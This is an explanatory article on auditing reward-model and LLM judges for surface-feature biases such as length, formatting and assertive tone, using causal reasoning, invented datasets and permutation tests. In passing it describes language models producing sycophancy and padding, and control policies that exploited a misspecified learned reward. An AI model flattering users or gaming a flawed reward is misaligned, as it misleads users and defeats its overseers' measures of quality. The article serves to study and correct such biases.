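# Testing whether reward-model judges respond to content quality or to features that go with it

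## Reward-model judges and the confounding problem

Developers of language models need scores for far more answers than people can read, so they leave much of the scoring to other models. A judge is a model that scores an answer or compares two answers to the same prompt. Some judges are reward models, which are networks trained on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to give each answer a score that is higher if people would prefer it. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to evaluate answers. Ideally, a judge responds to content quality, meaning how correct, relevant and complete an answer is for its prompt. It may instead respond to surface features, which are properties of an answer's presentation or origin, such as its length, its markdown, its confident tone or the model that wrote it.

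It is hard to tell whether a reward-model judge responds to content quality or to surface features, because the two often occur together. For example, an answer that covers more of the question tends to be longer. If a judge gives longer answers higher scores, the cause may be the length or the content, and the average scores look the same either way. A judge that rewards length can therefore be mistaken for one that rewards quality, or the reverse.

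### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred answer. The labels usually come from human annotators or a carefully prompted language model, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). They are not ground truth, because annotators work under instructions and time pressure and, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

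To turn such labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. In the form that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

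where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13; if it scores it 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare, so averaging scores over many prompts can mislead. The reward model is usually a language model with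 a small extra layer that computes the score from its internal state at the last token of the answer.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, worked out what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about annotators. Every answer must have one fixed true value. Each annotator must compare the two values after adding a personal bias to each, and the differences between those biases must follow the same logistic distribution whatever the texts are. The last condition matters for surface features because, if most annotators prefer long answers, that preference becomes part of the fitted score instead of averaging out as noise around the true value.

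Preference data also include very few comparisons per answer, typically just one. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a leaderboard where people vote between chatbots. Its 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each model appeared in over 26,000 on average, so an analyst can estimate every model's strength directly. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate score for each answer, let alone for answers that no annotator has seen. The reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, and training gives weight to whatever features predict the labels, which can easily include length.

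### Prompted judges, and what both kinds are for

A prompted judge needs no preference pairs of its own. It receives the answers and instructions, often including a rubric, and returns a score or a choice in words. In the experiments of *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), for example, the judge sees two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extractive method, then ranks them and writes an explanation. The experimenters change the summaries' source labels but not their texts. The explanation does not make such tests unnecessary, because it is also an output of the model, so the experimenters check whether the labels influence it as well as the ranking.

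*VoirDire* (2026) notes that prompted judges are popular because they scale beyond manual annotation and can apply task-specific criteria. Their best-known faults include position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer text. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) cites several works that document both.

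Reward models are used in post-training, where an algorithm adjusts a language model towards answers with higher scores. They are also used in evaluation and in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested best-of-N sampling on code and mathematics problems, and found that reward models that did better on its benchmark also picked better answers. A judge that depends on length distorts the ranking when it is used for evaluation, but changes the model itself when it is used for training.

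### Confounding, mediators and treatment effects

Confounding occurs when a surface feature and a judge's score move together because both go with another property of the answer, such as content quality. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a reward model responds to positive sentiment, but the negative answers in the data happen to contain more typos. The difference between the average scores for positive and negative answers then includes the effect of the typos, and it can be large even if sentiment has no effect on the reward model's scores.

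A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe an enthusiastic customer who writes a longer, more detailed product review, which other customers find more helpful. The enthusiasm makes the review more helpful by adding detail. Similarly, adding a missing step to a proof makes the answer both longer and better. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide questions such as whether the extra points count as a response to length, and it seems right that the answer depends on the use. A test that holds quality fixed excludes the effect that length has on the score through quality, while a test that lets quality change along with length includes it.

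What an auditor usually wants is the average treatment effect, the mean change in a judge's score if one feature changed and everything else stayed the same. Reber and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big(R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big)$$

where $R$ is the score, $X$ the prompt, $Y(1)$ the answer with the feature and $Y(0)$ the same answer without it. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, so the auditor has to estimate the effect by some indirect means.

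The word "confounder" can refer to different variables in different papers, which can mislead readers. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early work on length bias, calls length the confounder because it interferes with learning what people want. In a test of whether length affects the score, however, length is the suspected cause and quality is the confounder.

### Two judges with the same average

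Two claims about independence are easily confused. The first is that a surface feature is independent of quality in the data, so that, for example, long answers are correct as often as short ones. The second is that the judge's score is independent of the feature among answers of equal quality. The second can be true when the first is false, as a small invented dataset shows.

Half of all answers are long, and 80% of the long answers are correct, compared with 40% of the short ones. Judge A gives 2 points for correctness, Judge B gives 0.8 points for length, and neither gives points for anything else.

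| Type of answer | Number out of 100 | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Long, incorrect | 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Short, correct | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Short, incorrect | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Judge A gives long answers an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points and short answers 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, a difference of 0.8. Judge B gives long answers 0.8 and short answers 0, again a difference of 0.8. An auditor who compares the averages will report the same "length bias" for both.

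Comparing long and short answers of the same quality distinguishes A from B. A gives 2 points to both long and short correct answers, so the difference is 0, and it is also 0 among incorrect answers. For B, the difference is 0.8 in both groups. If someone could lengthen an answer without changing its correctness, these differences would also be the average treatment effects of length.

Accuracy on preference pairs is a less reliable guide to whether a judge responds to correctness than one might expect. If each judge compares a randomly drawn correct answer with a randomly drawn incorrect one, A is always right, while B picks the longer answer. Of the 60 correct answers, 40 (2/3) are long, and of the 40 incorrect answers, 10 (1/4) are long. The correct answer is longer with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and shorter with probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. In the remaining 5/12 of pairs, the lengths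 match and B guesses at random. So B picks the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 5/24 = 17/24, or about 71%, even though correctness makes no difference to it. With real labels, which contain mistakes, A would also score below 100%.

The same pairs show how a Bradley-Terry fit can produce something like judge B. Suppose length is the only feature available to the model and the labels are perfectly accurate. Where the lengths differ, the longer answer wins six times out of seven, and the loss is lowest when the model scores long answers ln 6, about 1.8 points, above short ones. This can happen even if no annotator likes long answers. A network that detected correctness perfectly would gain nothing from using length, but one that detects it imperfectly can lower its loss by using length as well. For this reason, most real reward models probably fall somewhere between A and B.

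Measurements on current models are ambiguous in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between score and length on RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models. The correlations are about 0.37 for one 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI, and 0.27 and 0.30 for two models from Skywork. These are raw correlations, and a model of type A would also show a positive correlation on a dataset where longer answers are better.

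Older evidence from outside language shows that a learned reward can be accurate on held-out pairs and still be bad. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 preferences for simulated control tasks, including one in which a robot scratches an itch. Accuracy was about as high on test pairs as on training pairs. Yet systems trained on the learned rewards did very badly on the true reward, and the learned rewards still ranked their behaviour above that of systems trained on the true reward. The test pairs came from the same kind of data as the training pairs, so a shortcut that worked in training also worked on the test.

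### How far equal scores at equal quality go

In the example, it would be a mistake to require judge A to give long and short answers the same average score. The long answers are correct more often, so A could close its 0.8-point gap only by giving less credit for correctness.

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a feature if its output would stay the same had the feature been different. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this definition to reward models, with length as the example. The pattern that invariance produces in the data depends on how the data arose. If the label comes first and shapes the text, as a viewer's rating of a film shapes the review, an invariant predictor's scores are independent of the feature among texts with the same label. If the text produces the label, and a hidden common cause links feature and label without any selection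 of the data, the scores are independent of the feature across all texts, whatever their label. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may discard useful information. Preference data fit both descriptions to some degree, because a writer's knowledge shapes the answer and the answer then produces the reader's label. Choosing between the conditions therefore requires an assumption about how the data arose.

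Even if a judge's verdicts satisfy the right independence condition, the judge may still respond to the feature being tested. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showed that invariance implies certain independences, but that no set of independences implies invariance or limits how often changing the feature would change the outcome. Suppose a pass/fail judge passes half of the long answers and half of the short ones. Its verdicts might never depend on length, or every verdict might flip if the length changed, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

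A scoring judge could similarly add 0.8 points for length on coding questions and subtract 0.8 on casual ones. In an even mixture of the two, the average treatment effect would be zero, so the effect needs to be measured for each kind of prompt as well as on average. Fawkes and Evans's results concern data that an analyst only observes. An auditor who can edit an answer and score it again is in a better position, provided the edit changes only the feature being tested.

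### What a reward model needs from its data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply causal reasoning to the training data. They treat a prompt and its two answers as the treatment and the preference label as the outcome. To generalise, a reward model has to predict the label a user would have given to a different prompt and pair of answers. Such predictions can be made from associations in the data if three assumptions hold.

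Consistency means that the label in the dataset is the one the user would give if shown that exact prompt and those answers. Unconfoundedness means that the texts a user sees are independent of how that user would judge them. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

Ordinary data collection breaks unconfoundedness whenever users write their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, a user's expertise, which the dataset does not record, affects both the texts that the user sees and the choice between them. Suppose that experts ask technical questions and like terse answers, while beginners ask everyday questions and like long explanations. A reward model trained on the pooled labels will learn to score terse answers higher on technical prompts. When a beginner asks a technical question, the model will give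 its highest score to an answer the beginner cannot follow. The texts alone do not reveal the problem, because unconfoundedness depends on who scores them. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would break the link between expertise and prompt. Recording expertise would also help, provided that every kind of user has some chance of seeing every kind of text, a condition known as overlap.

Positivity fails in a more basic way, because a dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and almost every answer a reward model scores in use is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add two assumptions. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of factors in the prompt and answers, such as correctness or politeness, determines the preference. Latent positivity means that all combinations of these factors can occur in the data, even though most individual texts never will.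 Under both assumptions, a model can in principle learn to score new texts from the ones it has seen.

In practice the factors are correlated. The invented dataset for judges A and B satisfies latent positivity, but only by a modest margin, since 20 of every hundred answers are short and correct and 10 are long and incorrect. If those 30 answers were removed, every long answer would be correct and every short one incorrect, and A and B would order every pair the same way. No amount of further data of that kind could help a training procedure or an auditor determine which of the two judges it has. Pairs of a short correct answer and a long incorrect one could, but they make up only one pair in twelve even in the original dataset.

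## Choosing a measure of content quality

The invented dataset recorded which answers were correct, which made it possible to tell judges A and B apart. An auditor of real data needs a reference measure, which is whatever stands in for content quality in a test, such as a verified answer, a human label or the verdict of a panel. Without one, the auditor cannot hold quality fixed, and so cannot tell whether long answers score well because they are long. Collecting more preference labels does not remove the need, because many reward functions fit the same preference data equally well, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

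### Four candidates

| Reference measure | What it captures | What it misses | Surface features that can sway it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified correctness | Whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests | Clarity, tone, completeness, and every prompt without a checkable answer | Few, except where the prompt itself sets a length or format |
| Ordinary human labels | What readers like overall | Errors that take effort to find | Length, confidence, formatting, tone |
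| Expert labels | Errors and omissions that only training reveals | A single standard, where experts disagree | Possibly the same ones, along with each expert's school of thought |
| Consensus of several models | What the models agree on | Faults that the models share | Any feature that the models favour in common |

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of judges. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that applies two of these measures. One part contains 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 models, collected on the public site Chatbot Arena. The other contains 2,555 prompts from mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tests, with 32 answers to each prompt and a verified label for every answer. The judges include a baseline that uses only the length of the answers.

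On the harder prompts in the human data, the length-only baseline agreed with 59.8% of the votes, more than five trained reward models did. On verified correctness it came last, with an average accuracy of 0.46, where guessing would give about 0.5. Its accuracy on coding problems was 0.31, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. Llama-3-OffsetBias, one of the five reward models that scored below it on human votes, came third on correctness with 0.64. The human votes and the correctness tests use different prompts, so some of the reversal may come from the tasks rather than the measure.

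However, human labels have an advantage over verified correctness when the goal is to predict human votes. Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models to train nine versions of one language model, then collected 12,190 new human votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy on human labels predicted those votes better than its accuracy on verified answers did. This is partly expected, because the same kind of voter supplied both the labels and the final votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final votes for style, the advantage of the human labels shrank slightly, while the correlations for verified correctness stayed the same.

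Experts can catch errors that voters miss, but they don't always share a standard. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate identical answers about mental health. The intraclass correlation for a single rater, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Interviews traced the disagreement to incompatible clinical frameworks rather than carelessness. The average of three such ratings may therefore be a score that none of the three would defend.

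A panel of models is cheap and always available, but in Frick and colleagues' data it added little. On the harder prompts, the best panel agreed with 68.6% of human votes and the best single judge with 67.7%. Contreras (2026) raises a more basic objection in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*: pooling judges reduces the noise that differs between them but leaves any bias they share. If every member favours long answers, the panel will score length as if it were quality. The problem is worst when the judge being tested resembles the panel, so tests of self-preference need gold scores for the judge's own answers from a source other than such a panel.

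### How presentation affects human labels

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the classic evidence against uncritically using human labels as the reference for content quality, though they are a natural choice because most reward models learn from them. In the paper's first experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten types of error, and a different group rated the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusals to answer had the largest weight, while factual errors and claims that contradicted the source text had much smaller weights.

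Hosking and colleagues also mixed in answers to the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory too, although neither property depends on the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have influenced the specific judgements.

The second experiment changed the style of the answers. Hidden instructions told five language models to respond cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively, or gave no direction about style. Two further instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, checked the answers for errors. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The factual error rates, excluding refusals, were as follows.

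| Style requested | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained the most errors. If an auditor used the crowdworkers' labels as the reference, a judge that rewarded confidence would appear to reward accuracy. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

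One limitation of these results is that the "experts" were the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. Another is that 300 answers across five styles leaves only about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for the small sample to explain. The models are also from 2023, and newer models' errors may be rarer or harder to spot. Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at .68, but Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers sounded more assertive.

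Newer evidence suggests that majority votes by human annotators are a weak reference for testing length bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), annotators voted on pairs of answers that tested five features. The agreement score counts a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds, and leaves out ties. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, and lowest for length, at 71.9%. Because the score cannot fall below 66.7%, the figure for length means that only about 16% of the 89 pairs had a unanimous vote. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous 25% of the time.

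Voters also differ between datasets. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test of the rule "prefer the neutral answer to the informative one". Where the rule applied, it matched 58.0% of the human labels in the PRISM dataset but 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena. An auditor could therefore find that the same judge undervalues information when compared with one set of labels and overvalues it when compared with the other.

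*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a site where the French government collects votes on chatbot answers, warns that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win even when the information is no better. It does not measure this, and adds that such effects are hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer. The speed of a response may also matter, and someone reading the text later could not detect it.

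### Desirability and information mass

Part of the difficulty is that "longer" can mean padded or more informative. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the two by splitting the quality that an annotator perceives into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $e$ is the annotator, $x$ the prompt and $z$ the answer. $D$ is desirability, the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. Hu and colleagues estimate it as conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer one could not predict from the prompt.

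They tested the split on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 was both the judge and the baseline, so an unchanged answer has a win rate of 50%. To vary desirability, they asked for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping entropy about the same. These answers all had win rates well below 50%, while answers written to be logical or relevant had win rates above 50%. They also pasted the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%.

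To vary information mass, they asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers. The concise ones won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones 65.8%. In a further test, GPT-4 wrote answers in five length bands:

| Average length in words | Win rate against the baseline (364 words on average) |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Entropy kept rising up to the longest band, but the win rate did not. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent.

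They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through information, but the experiments support this only in part. Entropy and word count rose together in the concise and detailed answers, so that comparison doesn't show which of them affected the judge. The pasted answers do separate the two, but an answer that repeats itself three times is annoying in itself, which could hide a modest preference for length. Desirability is also defined by what the annotator accepts. If the annotator is a judge that mistakes confidence for accuracy, that mistake becomes part of desirability, so an outside measure of correctness is still needed even with the split.

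### Is a preference for informative answers a bias?

One view is that a preference for detailed answers isn't a bias, because people ask questions to get information. Hu and colleagues had 25 language-model experts from the technology industry compare the same answers that GPT-4 judged. With the experts, concise answers won 10.8% of their comparisons with the baseline and detailed ones won 61.6%, a difference of 50.8 percentage points. With GPT-4, the difference was 49.9 points. By this test, GPT-4 responded to detail about as much as the experts did, and was if anything more favorable to short answers. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

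The opposing view is that information has value only if the reader needs it. One prompt in Hu and colleagues' paper asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a shorter one because such a simple question didn't call for an essay. People's preferences can be criticized too. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats annotators' shared preference for length or formatting as a bias in the labels, and proposes a way to correct preference training for such biases. The experimenters planted the biases in one of its two datasets, so they know how much to remove. The other dataset contains real annotators' choices, and nobody knows how much of their preference for length is really a preference for content.

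The disagreement is mostly about what the reference measure should include. If it is the correctness of the final answer, any credit a judge gives for helpful detail will count as bias. If it is overall human preference, anything the labellers like will count as quality, even padding. An auditor therefore has to decide whether completeness counts as quality before running the test, preferably for each kind of prompt, because readers want a yes or no to some prompts and a tutorial for others.

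### When length counts as relevant

Lamparth and colleagues give a formal definition that makes the role of the reference measure explicit. Let $R(x,y)$ be the true reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be a list of measurable features of the answer. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, given the prompt and the other features, the expected true reward does not depend on it:

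$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big]$$

Any other feature is structurally relevant. The averages are taken over the audit distribution, the fixed set of answers the auditor uses to test the judge.

In the dataset for judges A and B, the same answers can make length relevant or spurious, depending on which other features are listed. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If length is the only feature listed, the expected reward is 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, so length is relevant. If correctness is also listed, the expected reward is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one, whatever the length, so length is spurious.

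Length will probably count as relevant in practice because no list of features captures everything that makes a fuller answer better. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as a mixed case, which contributes to quality through comprehensiveness but also goes with hedging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the padding models produce when unsure. Under the definition, a feature is either wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant, so length counts as relevant even if half the extra words are padding. Separating the useful part from the rest requires data beyond preferences, such as edited answers or gold labels.

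The definition also fails without overlap. Suppose that all long answers in the dataset were correct and all short ones incorrect. Length would add no information about the reward once correctness was known, and correctness would add none once length was known, so both would count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues therefore assume that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. They admit that this assumption is fragile for real text, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

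### Three verdicts on a judge

When researchers call a judge "biased" towards a feature, they may mean that the judge uses the feature at all, uses it more than people do, or uses it more than quality warrants.

A nonzero average treatment effect shows that a judge responds to a feature. To measure the effect, the auditor doesn't need to know how good each answer is, but does need some assurance that quality did not change along with the feature. The effect does not by itself show a fault in the judge, because a judge that never responded to formatting would also fail to penalize a long answer with no paragraph breaks.

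To show that a judge uses a feature more than people do, the auditor needs human ratings of the same answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses this standard, defining bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share. Two annotators and five prompted judges compared 30 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair in markdown and the other in plain prose. The people chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which is too close to half to show any preference. Four of the five judges chose it almost every time, while GPT-4o chose it at close to the human rate. A high rate does not necessarily indicate a strong preference, because a judge with a slight but perfectly consistent preference for markdown would choose it whenever the answers were otherwise equal, while people with the same slight preference would sometimes choose plain prose.

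A similar problem affects a comparison by Contreras, who collected 2,500 answers from 25 language models and had three prompted judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate them for verbosity, meaning disclaimers, preambles and other unrequested material. No judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with average word count at r = .87 (95% interval .79 to .96), compared with .44 (.08 to .73) for people's ratings. The judges apparently treated verbosity as almost the same thing as word count, much more than people did.

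The gap between the correlations of .44 and .87 is probably smaller than it looks. Random noise in ratings weakens any correlation, and the human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only .31, where 1 means no noise. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which gives .44/√.31, or about .79. That is not far from .87, although with 25 models the corrected figure is very uncertain. The ratings also measure wordiness rather than quality, so the result shows that judges rely on length when they assess verbosity, but not that they reward length.

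A judge can agree with people and still use a feature more than quality warrants. If it favoured assertive answers exactly as much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, it would match them perfectly and still give assertiveness far too much weight. It could also disagree with them because it caught errors they missed. To tell whether a judge overuses a feature, the auditor needs a reference that does not share the suspected bias, and verified correctness is the safest one where it exists. In Frick and colleagues' verified data, longer answers were correct no more often than shorter ones, so a judge had no quality-based reason to favour length there. For open-ended prompts, the auditor has to rely on experts, and if they agree as little as the three psychiatrists did, the data may not be enough to determine how much weight length deserves.

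## Finding which features vary with quality in a preference dataset

An auditor who has a reference measure of quality can check which surface features vary with quality in a dataset and how often each feature fails to match it. This requires only the answers and labels, so the auditor can do it before any judge scores the answers.

### The audit in order

The auditor first lists candidate features. Almost any list should include length, markdown, confident tone and refusals. It should also include which model wrote each answer and which annotator labelled it, if the dataset records this. Reading a few dozen pairs usually reveals features the auditor would not have guessed.

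The auditor then measures how each feature differs between preferred and rejected answers. For length, the auditor subtracts the rejected answer's word count from the preferred answer's in every pair and averages the results. For a feature that is either present or absent, the auditor can count the pairs in which only the preferred answer has it and those in which only the rejected answer does. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* looked for this kind of skew in training data. A large difference shows that a reward model could lower its loss by using the feature, but it doesn't show whether annotators liked the feature itself or something that came with it.

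Then the auditor calculates how strongly each feature correlates with the reference measure and with the other features. In the invented dataset for judges A and B, the correlation between length and correctness is

$$\frac{40\times 30-10\times 20}{\sqrt{50\times 50\times 60\times 40}}\approx 0.41$$

A feature can correlate with the labels but not with the reference measure, as length did in Frick and colleagues' data. Correlations among the features matter because, if nearly every long answer has headings, an apparent preference for length may be a preference for headings.

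Finally, the auditor counts the pairs in which the better answer has less of the feature. Even a moderate correlation of 0.41 can leave very few such pairs.

### Shuffling labels within prompts

A permutation test estimates how easily a difference between preferred and rejected answers could arise by chance. The auditor shuffles the labels at random, recalculates the difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original.

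The auditor should shuffle correctness labels only among answers to the same prompt. Suppose a dataset mixes easy factual questions, whose answers are short and mostly correct, with hard proofs, whose answers are long and mostly wrong. Across the whole dataset, longer answers are wrong more often, even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt is correct just as often as the shorter. Shuffling labels across prompts would remove the difference in accuracy between easy and hard prompts, so the real correlation would seem unusually strong compared with the shuffled ones. Shuffling within prompts preserves each prompt's number of correct answers and its range of lengths. The test then measures only whether length and correctness are related within a prompt, which is what matters for a judge choosing between two answers to the same question.

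For preference pairs, each shuffle swaps the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in each pair with probability one half. If the longer answer is preferred in all of ten pairs, only one shuffle in 1,024 will match that result. If it is preferred in 60 of 100, about 5.7% of shuffles will give a split at least as uneven in either direction. The method also works with more than two answers per prompt. If a prompt has four answers and the two correct ones are also the two longest, that would happen by chance one time in six. For five such prompts, the probability is one in 7,776.

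In a large dataset, even a tiny effect can have a small p-value. If the longer answer wins 51.5% of 10,000 pairs, the p-value is about 0.003, though using length would barely help a reward model. Testing many features also produces false alarms, an average of 1.6 for 32 irrelevant features at the 5% level. To correct for this, the auditor can record the largest standardised difference across all the features in each shuffle and compare every observed difference with those maxima. A few annotators with strong tastes can also make a feature look generally popular, so if a handful of people labelled everything, the auditor should swap all of each person's labels together.

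### Overlap and the one pair in twelve

The invented dataset has overlap, because it contains both good and bad answers at each length. The table shows how judges A and B handle pairs from the dataset that have one correct and one incorrect answer. The table also includes a judge C, which gives 1 point for correctness and 2 points for length.

| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Share of pairs | Judge A (correctness) | Judge B (length) | Judge C (both) |
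|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | 1/2 | Right | Right | Right |
| Same length as the other | Same length as the other | 5/12 | Right | Guesses | Right |
| Short | Long | 1/12 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Judge C always chooses a long answer over a short one, yet it picks the correct answer in 11 of 12 pairs (92%). Its fault appears only in pairs where the short answer is correct and the long one is wrong.

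Those few pairs also provide most of the evidence against a judge that uses length alone. A judge that picks the short correct answer even once cannot be B, whereas B gets half of the same-length pairs right by guessing. In an invented dataset with only two lengths, there are enough same-length pairs to provide strong evidence too. But real answers seldom have exactly the same length, so most of the pairs in the same-length row would move into the other two rows.

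An audit of 600 pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer would contain about 50 informative pairs, in which the correct answer is short and the incorrect one is long. If a judge got 70% of those 50 right, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 83%, compared with 66% to 74% for the same accuracy on all 600. Among random pairs, only 4 in 100 are informative, since about half have two correct or two incorrect answers. An auditor can search for informative pairs, but a judge's accuracy on the resulting set will differ from its accuracy on ordinary data.

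A dataset can have overlap as a whole but not within individual prompts. If all the short correct answers were replies to factual questions and all the long incorrect ones were replies to coding questions, no prompt would have one of each. The auditor would have no informative pairs, even though a table of the pooled answers would show overlap.

### Features chosen in advance

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, carried out an early audit with a fixed list of features. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences collected by the AI developer Anthropic. Their 24 features included truthfulness, politeness, conciseness, authoritativeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. For each feature, GPT-4 decided which of the two answers had more of it, or that they were similar. A logistic regression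 then predicted the human label from all the features at once:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer $B$ has more, and 0 if they have similar amounts. The weight of feature $i$ is $\alpha_i$.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels in a held-out set of 1,000 pairs. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data reached about 72%. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

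Correlated features made some of the effect estimates unreliable. The list had separate entries for agreeing with beliefs the user stated and agreeing with beliefs the user only implied, and an answer that does one will often do the other. The combined effect can then be estimated more precisely than each feature's share of it, and a higher estimate for one feature goes with a lower estimate for the other. The correlation between the two estimates was −0.3, the most negative in the analysis, and Sharma and colleagues reported only the combined effect. They also repeated the regression with a sixth of the data left out, and again with individual features left out. Agreement with the user stayed near the top of the ranking throughout, but authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher.

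The list has another weakness as a way to separate quality from presentation. Several entries, such as truthful, relevant and logically sound, are judgements of quality, and they came from GPT-4 rather than a verified reference. If GPT-4 missed errors in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, part of the effect of assertiveness would appear in the regression as an effect of truthfulness.

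### Features learned from the data

With a fixed list, researchers can test only the features its compilers thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) derives the list from the dataset in three steps.

The method starts with a text embedding of each answer, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents what the text is about and how it is written. For each pair, it subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. It then trains a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks its input into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This one has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

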